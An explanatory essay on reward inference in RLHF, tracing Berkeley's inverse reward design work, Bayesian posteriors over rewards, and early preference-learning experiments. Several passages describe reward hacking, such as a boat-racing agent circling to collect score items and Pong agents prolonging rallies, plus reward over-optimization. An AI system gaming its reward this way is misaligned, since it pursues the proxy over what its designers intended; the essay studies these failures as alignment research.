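# Why Bayesian Reward Inference Was Only Partly Taken Up in Industrial RLHF

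## Reward inference, reward models and what would count as uptake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare outputs, and developers fit a second model to predict which output a person would prefer. They then train the first system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Most chatbots since then have been trained with some version of it.

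Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a machine should treat a stated goal as evidence about what people want, and keep a probability distribution over the goals they might have had in mind. Their reason was that people who write down a goal for a machine nearly always leave something out. The companies that later trained language models mostly took the simpler approach of fitting one model of human preferences and optimizing against it. Parts of the Berkeley proposal did reach industrial practice, and there are several competing explanations for why the rest did not.

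### Rewards and evidence about them

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores what a system does, and training adjusts the system to increase its reward. The true reward is the function that would rank outcomes the way the people concerned want. Because nobody observes the true reward, developers use a proxy reward, a substitute written by hand or fitted to data.

A house-sitter can face a small version of this problem. It is November, and the owner has left a note dated July that says "Water the plants every day." The note is a proxy for what the owner wants. The owner may want daily watering in every season, or may want moist soil, which took daily watering in the July heat but now takes only weekly watering.

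Suppose the sitter knows something about houseplants and, before reading the note, thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner wants daily watering and an 80% chance that the owner wants moist soil. These probabilities are the prior. The likelihood is the probability that an owner with a given wish would have written this note. In July, an owner with either wish would have written much the same note, so suppose the likelihood is 0.9 for both. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Here the posterior is still 20% and 80%, so the sitter has learned nothing from the note about which wish the owner has, which is what matters in November. If the owner had written the note in November, the likelihoods would differ, perhaps 0.9 for daily watering and 0.1 for moist soil. The products would then be 0.18 and 0.08, and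 the posterior would be about 69% and 31%.

The sitter still has to decide what to do. They could act as if the more likely wish were certain. Or, because too much water kills a plant while a dry day rarely does, they could water sparingly or call the owner.

### The three-stage pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used to train InstructGPT, and that method became the standard one. In the first step, supervised tuning, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts.

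The second stage produces the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of another 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then took a tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the last layer, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952:

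$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_A)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_A)}+e^{r^*(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_A)-r^*(x,y_B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are two responses, $\succ$ means "preferred to," $r^*$ is the unobserved reward behind the person's choices, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, the person picks either with probability 50%. If the rewards differ by 1, the person picks the higher-reward response with probability 73%, and if they differ by 2, with probability 88%. The model needs to allow for inconsistent choices because OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference in rewards matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction.

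Developers fit the reward model by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other one. $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points lower. Minimizing the loss gives the $\phi$ that makes the labelers' actual choices most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood, and it produces a point estimate, which is a single best-fitting reward.

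Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model answers fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

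Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses, with parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the supervised stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which proposes training on the comparisons without a separate reward model, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones. Ouyang and colleagues used it to guard against reward over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

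*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how recipes have since grown from this single pipeline to training many specialist models and merging them into one, a practice that is common but not universal in 2026. "Standard RLHF" still means the three stages above.

### Four parts of the Bayesian framing

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put the Berkeley line of thought in its most general form. They treat anything a person does to guide a machine as a choice from a set of options. Picking the better of two outputs is plainly a choice. So is switching a robot off, since the person could have left it running, and so is writing down one reward function when others were available. In simplified form, their model of the person is

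$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(b\, r(c)\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(b\, r(c')\big)}$$

where $C$ is the set of options, $c$ the one chosen, $r(c)$ the reward of the behavior that the option stands for, and $b$ a measure of how reliably the person picks well. With two options and $b=1$ this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. A machine can then apply Bayes' rule, $P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\,P(r)$, and update its distribution over rewards after each choice.

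The framing combines four things that a developer could adopt separately:

1. a model of how human signals arise from the true reward;
2. a posterior over rewards, where standard practice has a point estimate;
3. attention to the context in which the person gave the signal;
4. use of the remaining uncertainty to act cautiously or to ask.

Standard RLHF models human signals with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss above is its likelihood. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes reward modeling as an incomplete Bayesian calculation. Developers look for the single most probable setting of the parameters, and the usual methods for preventing overfitting act as a prior. On this reading, the industrial and Berkeley methods share a likelihood, but the industrial method keeps only the peak of the posterior and discards its width. The Bradley–Terry model does not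 require this. A Stanford course, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, teaches both maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference as ways to fit it, the first for speed and scale and the second for measuring uncertainty. Jeon and colleagues noted that the full calculation is often intractable, and that work with neural networks had recently used maximum likelihood instead.

The width matters most where data are scarce. A reward model might score two answers at 2.0, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 2.2 for the first, because thousands of comparisons bear on it, and −3 to 7 for the second, because almost none do. A point estimate ranks them equal. An optimizer that searches through enough poorly covered answers will also find some that score high by chance. The uncertainty about such answers is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison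 of methods, finds that most approaches to reward modeling still overlook this kind of uncertainty.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) focuses on context, inferring the true reward from a hand-written one and the environment its designer had in mind. It argues that if two rewards would have led to similar behavior in that environment, the machine should treat them as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down. The same reasoning applies to the house-sitter's July note. The RLHF loss, by contrast, takes only a prompt and two responses as inputs. It leaves out who compared the responses, what instructions they were given and what alternatives were on offer. These omissions can matter, as InstructGPT shows. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but for the final evaluations they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness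 first, because the researchers cared most about those. The training comparisons reflect the earlier priority, which the loss does not record.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine that avoids risk or asks for help when the right answer is unclear. Jeon and colleagues added a rule that the machine should request the kind of feedback expected to reduce its uncertainty most. In their small test environments, this meant requesting demonstrations first and comparisons later. Standard RLHF has a rough substitute for this caution in the KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from the reference model. But the penalty for a given distance is the same whether the reward model has seen many similar answers or none. Developers can also ask for more feedback by collecting new comparisons on the latest model and repeating the last two stages, but without a posterior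 they have less information about which comparisons are worth paying for.

A developer can adopt some of these parts without the others. A posterior by itself may change nothing. A system that maximizes its average reward over the posterior, with no chance to ask questions, behaves just like a system with a single reward function equal to that average. A developer could also keep records of context without ever computing a posterior. RLHF included the model of human signals from the start, so the open question is what happened to the other three parts, and the answer may differ for each.

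### How to judge an explanation

Uptake here means that a developer used one of the parts of Bayesian reward inference to train a model that people then used. A research paper by a company's staff shows interest and skill, but does not count as uptake.

Most of the explanations sound plausible, so it helps to test each in the same way. An obstacle can explain a choice only if it existed when developers made that choice. OpenAI described InstructGPT in March 2022, so a method that appeared in 2023 can't explain why the company left something out, although it might explain why nobody added it later.

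A good explanation should also hold for developers who do not sell anything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published its full Tülu 3 recipe in 2024. Lambert summarizes it as about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. None of these stages keeps a distribution over rewards, so the profit motive cannot be the full explanation. The comparison is imperfect, however, because some of Tülu 3's instruction data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, and a laboratory that uses industry's data may also adopt its practices.

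The hardest requirement is that uptake should have grown where the obstacle was removed. Cost is one obstacle that can be tested this way. Researchers most often measure reward uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, and training several large models is expensive. Researchers have since attached several small scoring heads to one shared language model instead, a design that *RewardUQ* includes in its tests. If expense was the main obstacle, these cheaper ensembles should have spread. Their absence among developers who could afford them would mean there was another obstacle.

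Judging uptake requires knowing what developers did, but the leading companies publish little about their pipelines. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether a company discloses every stage of a model's development and the learning objective of each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may come from changes in the indicators and the companies scored. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Open projects also have gaps. As of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, which would provide most of the context. If a company doesn't mention reward uncertainty,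 that is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't use it. An open recipe with its code and loss functions is much better evidence, but only of what the developers who published it did.

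## 2016–2018: Inferring the intended reward from a written one

In 2016 the Berkeley group proposed assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows. A year later, in their work on inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what a machine should conclude when the human has only written down a reward function, the simplest way to tell a machine what to do. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to infer a probability distribution over rewards. The new step in inverse reward design was to treat the written reward as another human action to explain.

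### A reward that leaves out lava

The running example has an engineer, Alice, and a mobile robot, Rob. Alice expects Rob to cross lawns and dirt paths on the way to a target. She trains a perception system to recognize these surfaces and writes a reward that favors reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Rob then comes to some lava, which the perception system was never trained on. Its output there is meaningless, and so is the reward Rob computes from it, so Rob may drive into the lava.

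The maps Alice had in mind had no lava, so adding a heavy penalty for lava to her reward would not have changed the driving on them. Her reward is therefore no evidence about whether she wants lava avoided. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build their method on the assumption that designers are likely to write a given proxy reward to the extent that it leads to behavior with a high true reward in the training environment.

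The same assumption covers reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that the designer never intended. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes an example from a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded the boat for the game's score, and it learned to go in circles, in the wrong direction, collecting an item that raised the score. If high scores and wins had always gone together in the races the designers looked at, a reward for winning would have fitted those races just as well. A machine that takes this into account should treat both score and winning as possible intended rewards.

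The dissertation argues that written rewards are useful despite being unreliable, because they let people describe behavior they could not produce themselves. For example, people cannot steer a robot arm with seven joints by setting each motor by hand, but they can say where the gripper should go and let a planner work out the motion.

### The designer model

The training environment $\tilde M$ consists of states, available actions and the probability of each next state, but no reward. A route $\xi$ through it has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on dirt or grass. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice's proxy reward uses the weights $\tilde w$, and the true reward uses $w^*$.

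Alice needs some idea of what the robot will do with the reward she writes. The method assumes she expects it to pick routes at random, with a strong preference for those that score well under the proxy: $\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\exp(\tilde w^\top\phi(\xi))$. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

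The expectation is the average true reward of the routes that the proxy produces. The parameter $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and is unrelated to the KL coefficient in RLHF, which is also written $\beta$. She writes a proxy at random if $\beta$ is zero, and almost always writes one of the best available if it is very large.

Bayes' rule turns this around. Let $\phi_v$ be the average features of the routes a robot takes when it plans with proxy $v$. For Alice's own proxy this is $\phi_{\tilde w}$. The posterior probability that the true reward is $w$ is

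$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi_{\tilde w})}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi_{v})\,dv$$

where $P(w)$ is the prior and the integral runs over every proxy Alice could have written.

In a small example, each step subtracts 1 from the reward. Crossing grass subtracts either another 2 or nothing more, and crossing lava subtracts either another 6 or nothing more. This gives four possible rewards, all equally likely in advance, and Alice has to write one of them. The training map has a two-step route across grass and a three-step route over dirt. Alice writes the reward that penalizes grass and ignores lava. For simplicity, the robot always takes the best route under this proxy reward, which here is the dirt route.

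Two of the four proxies lead the robot over dirt and the other two lead it over grass. If grass really costs 2 extra, the dirt route is worth −3 and the grass route −4. With $\beta=1$, the probability that Alice writes the proxy she did is then $e^{-3}/(2e^{-3}+2e^{-4})$, or about 0.37. If grass costs nothing extra, the grass route is worth −2, and the probability is $e^{-3}/(2e^{-3}+2e^{-2})$, or about 0.13. The posterior probability that grass is costly is therefore 73%.

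These sums don't include the cost of lava, so the posterior probability that lava is costly stays at its prior of 50%, even though Alice's reward sets that cost to zero. Trusting Alice more, with $\beta=5$, raises the probability that grass is costly above 99% but leaves the probability for lava at 50%.

### Why the posterior is hard to compute

The example required four planning problems, one for each proxy. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there would be ten billion.

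Bayesian calculations can often avoid computing an integral like this. Many use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that compares the current guess with a new one and moves or stays according to the ratio of their probabilities. Any constant that is the same for both guesses cancels out, but $\tilde Z(w)$ differs between candidates $w$, so it stays in the ratio. *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2012; first presented in 2006) named such problems "doubly intractable". The sampler is exact only after infinitely many iterations, and each iteration requires an infeasible computation. Reward design makes that computation even harder, because every term inside the integral depends on the solution to a planning problem.

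The constant also can't be dropped. Without $\tilde Z(w)$, a candidate true reward that gives every possible route an extra 100 points would seem to explain anything Alice wrote very well, since every proxy leads to high reward under it. The constant corrects for this by comparing what Alice wrote with what she could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to hearing "some of the apples are red." Listeners conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

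They tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies $w_1,\dots,w_N$:

$$\hat Z(w)=\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi_w)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ stands for the features that result from planning with $w_i$. The extra first term counts the candidate $w$ among the rewards Alice might have written. Including it worked better in practice, probably because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and planning with $w$ gives the highest reward under $w$. (The 2017 paper prints this term without the exponential and $\beta$; Hadfield-Menell restores them in the dissertation.) The robot can reuse the sampled plans, but it must still solve one new planning problem for each candidate reward.

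The other approximation integrates over the routes through the map instead of over proxies. This makes the calculation the same as a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under Alice's proxy in the training environment, then treats that behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, where $\beta$ is larger the more skilled the robot assumes she is. The numbers in her reward function affect the result only through the behavior they produce on the training map.

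### A posterior needs a planner that uses it

Suppose the robot from the example now reaches a map with lava. The direct route takes two steps and crosses the lava, while a detour takes six and avoids it. The direct route is worth −2 if lava is harmless and −8 if it is not. These possibilities are equally likely, so the direct route is worth −5 on average. The detour is worth −6 either way.

A robot that maximizes its average reward goes through the lava, because it acts as if it had a single average reward:

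$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w^\top\phi(\xi)\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}_w[w]\big)^\top\phi(\xi)$$

In this example, that reward subtracts an extra 3 for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning this way ignores the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. The posterior may still help, since its mean can be a better reward than the proxy.

A robot that plans for the worst case compares −8 with −6 and takes the detour, although the detour is worse by 1 on average. Asking Alice first would do better than either route. If she says that lava is harmless, the robot takes the direct route for −2, and otherwise it takes the detour for −6. The average is −4, so asking is worthwhile as long as the question itself reduces the reward by less than 1.

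The 2017 experiments used worst-case planning. The robot draws a set of samples $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and picks the route whose lowest score across them is highest:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\min_{w\in\{w_i\}}\;w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

A stricter version takes the minimum separately at every step, so one sample can supply the worst case for lava and another the worst case for grass. This was much more robust. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests the reason is that a limited number of samples may not include one with pessimistic rewards for every kind of terrain.

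Worst-case planning also needs a fixed reference point. Adding a constant to every route's score under one sampled reward function doesn't change which route scores highest under it, but it can change which sample looks worst. The researchers tried three reference points: the robot's starting position, the average behavior in training, and a measure of all the reward available on the map. Average training behavior worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

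### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a grid on which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava square when it used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and when it took the proxy reward literally.

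In two simple conditions, the robot could identify terrain directly. The first tested for side effects. The robot had a feature for lava, but no training map had given the designer a reason to set its weight correctly. The second tested for reward hacking, using two sensors that agreed about every square in training. In the test, one sensor classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that took its proxy reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the first sensor. Under inverse reward design, a reward based on the second sensor was equally probable, so worst-case planning sent the robot to squares that both sensors identified as targets.

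In two harder conditions, the robot no longer saw terrain labels. For each square, it received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers took 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear reward directly to the numbers. In the classifier condition, they trained a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to its labels.

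The robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in both simple conditions. The raw-observation results were much the same, even though those robots had no feature for lava. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier had to put each lava square into one of three familiar categories, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one square a target. Inference was also harder because it required finding a linear reward that matched behavior produced by a nonlinear classifier.

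These results support combining the posterior with worst-case planning. They are weaker evidence for the posterior alone, because the main experiment included no robot that planned with the posterior mean. The raw-observation result is more convincing than the results from the two simple conditions, because the researchers had already used those conditions to compare versions of their planner and pick one.

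### What the method requires, and where it fails

A robot that uses inverse reward design has to be given five things:

1. the proxy that the designer wrote;
2. the set of proxies the designer could have written;
3. the environment the designer had in mind;
4. a model of how the designer expected the robot to behave under each proxy;
5. a set of possible true rewards, with a prior over them.

Inverse reward design also needs a value for $\beta$. In Lavaland, the researchers had all the inputs because they built the maps and wrote the rewards themselves. Elsewhere, the hardest input to obtain may be a record of the situations engineers had in mind when they wrote the reward, since they save their reward code more reliably.

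Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses. Worst-case planning avoids anything unfamiliar, so a robot that steers clear of lava will also steer clear of a giant pot of gold. They expected that using the posterior well would depend on asking the designer follow-up questions. Planning during inference was a bottleneck, and they hoped that approximate planners would help. The method considered only linear rewards, and it fails if none of them comes close to the true one. For instance, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three would be unlikely to express what Alice wants. Their model of Alice's mistakes was also simple and did not allow for systematic bias, and they had not tested it on real designers.

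All these obstacles were known more than four years before OpenAI described InstructGPT, so they could have contributed to industry's choice. Some became easier to deal with over the next few years.

### Asking the designer

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, took up the suggestion about follow-up questions. In their example, Alice is setting up an assistant that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a reward that only penalizes price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, and she stops there. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, so the assistant buys one the next time it shops.

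Ordinary inverse reward design can't fix this, because it learns from the finished reward only that the $7 flight was best. Active inverse reward design has Alice choose between two candidate rewards, neither of which leads to her favorite flight. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which is evidence that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her.

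Comparisons between second-rate options can reveal a great deal. Suppose there are four possible proxies and Alice never makes a mistake. Asking for the best one has four possible answers, while a series of pairwise questions can establish the full order, of which there are 24. The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\mathcal{H}[\text{answer}]-\mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\mathcal{H}[\text{answer}\mid r^*]\big]$$

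$\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favors questions whose answers the machine can't predict. The second removes questions that are unpredictable only because Alice would be unsure of her answer.

Small questions also reduce the computation needed. The normalizing constant covers only the few rewards on offer, and the machine can work out the behavior for a pool of rewards in advance, so it does no planning while Alice answers questions of this kind. This removes much of the 2017 bottleneck, at least where the planning problems are small enough to solve beforehand.

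Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They measured regret, the true reward lost by not acting on the true reward. Ordinary inverse reward design did better at first, because choosing from all the proxies at once is very informative. Small random queries overtook it after as few as five questions, and carefully chosen queries did better still.

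In one of their tests, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the machine assumed it was linear. The posterior became narrow but wrong, and regret stayed high. Because the machine's uncertainty was low, it would not have triggered caution or further questions. The tests also favored the method because the simulated Alice who gave the answers followed the same choice model that the machine assumed, with the same $\beta$.

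Asking about rewards still can't show how bad lava is if the training environment has none, as the paper acknowledged. The robot behaves the same whatever value a candidate reward assigns to lava, so Alice has nothing to compare. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) had the machine propose new environments instead. The designer writes a reward, the machine looks for a situation in which it would learn the most about what the designer wants from a revised reward, and the designer revises. In a simplified driving task, an autonomous car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The current reward tended to fail in the proposed situations, and the car's behavior in new environments improved faster than with the alternatives.

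This addresses the cause of Alice's problem, because if the machine shows her lava during development, she can mention it. But it needs a simulator or learned model that can produce lava. He and Dragan also had to simplify the inference. They represented the posterior by a set of sampled rewards, looked only one question ahead, and chose each question on the assumption that the designer's next answer would be exactly right.

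### Combining several written rewards

Designers often test a reward in several environments, and fixing it for one can break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and left the machine to reconcile them. They called this independent reward design. If $\tilde w_i$ is the proxy written for environment $\tilde M_i$, and the designer writes each one without regard to the others, the evidence multiplies:

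$$P(w\mid\tilde w_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)$$

Unlike the Lavaland work, this paper tested its method with people. Thirty participants adjusted sliders to set rewards for a grid world, and sixty did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a table and a vase. Across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one for all of them. Regret in new environments was 69.8% lower, and ratings for ease of use were 84.6% higher.

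The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, people had to weigh all the features each time, and the two methods performed about equally. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so they did not have to decide what they wanted.

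Some of the improvement came from Bayesian inference and some from dividing up the task. When the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward people had written for all the grid worlds, its regret fell, but separate rewards still did better.

The robots in these studies planned with the posterior mean, and Ratner and colleagues noted that this disregards uncertainty. Mindermann and colleagues also judged their method by the behavior the posterior mean produced, as did He and Dragan in their experiments with simulated designers. The measured gains in all three projects therefore come from finding a better single reward. The follow-ups used uncertainty to choose questions, but they add little to Lavaland's evidence that a robot should act cautiously under the remaining uncertainty.

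Multiplying the evidence also assumes that the model of each source is roughly right. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what happens when a model is wrong. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Perhaps she says it to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat better and keeps giving in. A machine will confidently infer that she prefers toast if it learns from her words, or cake if it learns from her actions.

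Bayes' rule handles conflicting sources badly. Suppose one source puts the value of cake at +5 and the other at −5, each with a standard deviation of 1. With normal distributions and a flat prior, the posterior is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Combining the sources makes the machine more certain than either would alone, but of a value that is very unlikely according to both. The aim was for conflict to make the machine less certain.

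Their alternative, multitask inverse reward design, mixes the behavior the two rewards produce instead of their numbers. It simulates some routes under one reward and some under the other, in random proportions, then finds a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with new proportions gives a distribution over rewards. They proved that following any reward in this distribution yields at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

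They also used more than the distribution's mean. Their robot penalized any action that, compared with doing nothing, reduced what it could still achieve under the possible rewards. Only losses counted, so a gain under one reward could not offset a loss under another. In a toy kitchen, the robot could turn flour into pasta, or into dough for either cake or toast. One reward strongly favored cake, the other toast, and both assigned a small value to pasta. If both strong preferences might be mistaken, the robot should save the flour, because pasta could turn out to be the right choice. If at least one is correct, it should make dough. The researchers needed two versions of their method to produce both behaviors, because more protection against mistaken rewards left the robot with less guidance about what to do.

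The kitchen environment was small enough for exact planning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warned that realistic environments could require a prohibitive amount of computation, since each sample from the distribution requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. They suggested that Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over their parameters, might represent the posterior with less computation.

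## 2017–2020: Human comparisons replace the written reward

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that someone has written, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write even a rough one. A robot that scrambles eggs would need a reward computed from its sensor readings, and it is far from clear what the formula should be. But a person can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In 2017, the year of the Lavaland experiments, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, described their method as a special case of Berkeley's assistance games in which the human can only state preferences.

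### Learning from pairs of clips

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, an agent played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot, and learned to maximize the reward that a neural network predicted. The second picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior, and a contractor chose the better clip, declared a tie or clicked "can't tell." The third refitted the network to the answers so far, and the agent continued training with the updated predictions.

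The researchers fitted the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, taking a clip's reward to be the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. They also assumed that contractors answer at random 10% of the time, which changes a predicted probability of $\hat P$ to $0.9\hat P+0.05$. This limits what any one answer can add to the loss to about 3. Without it, mistakenly choosing a clip that scores 10 points lower than the other would add about 10.

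Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models instead of one. They trained each on its own bootstrap sample, which was the same size as the full set of comparisons but drawn from it at random with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. Models fitted this way should agree where the data determine the reward, but can differ where data are scarce. They rescaled each model's output and trained the agent on the average.

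The system used disagreement among the three models to choose which pairs of clips to ask about. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, predicted the answer to each with all three models, and sent the contractor the pairs with the highest variance. If the models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the pair is worth asking about. If all three give it 50%, the variance is zero. The models agree that the clips are about equally good, so the contractor's answer would be mostly noise. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and would have preferred to calculate the expected value of each answer.

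Early RLHF used a rough stand-in for a posterior to choose which comparisons to ask people to make, but not to make the agent cautious, because the agent maximized the average predicted reward.

In the robotics tasks, the method performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons as training on the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

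### What the ablations showed

The researchers removed components one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These tests used a simulated labeler that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

One version kept the three reward models but chose pairs at random. Another used a single reward model, also with random pairs, so comparing the two shows the effect of averaging. Christiano and colleagues plotted the results as learning curves without giving numbers. They had included the ensemble because early experiments suggested that it helped, but they reported that choosing pairs by the models' disagreement made performance worse on some tasks.

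The tests of the fitting step gave clearer results. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the true numerical scores, probably because the scores varied so much in scale. On Atari, neither was consistently better. The reward model also learned far more from each comparison of clips than from each comparison of single frames.

When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximized this part behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

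### How the ensemble disappeared

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues dropped the ensemble in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They combined comparisons with demonstrations by an expert player on nine games, using up to 6,800 labels, most of them simulated. They fitted one reward model and picked clips at random. They wrote that they would ideally have used uncertainty to choose clips, but that the 2017 ensemble had done no better than random choice and had slowed updates to the reward model.

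This is the only reason this line of papers gives for dropping the ensemble, and it concerns only which questions to ask. It does not address whether disagreement within the ensemble could have made the agent more careful, and the 2017 agent did not use disagreement that way.

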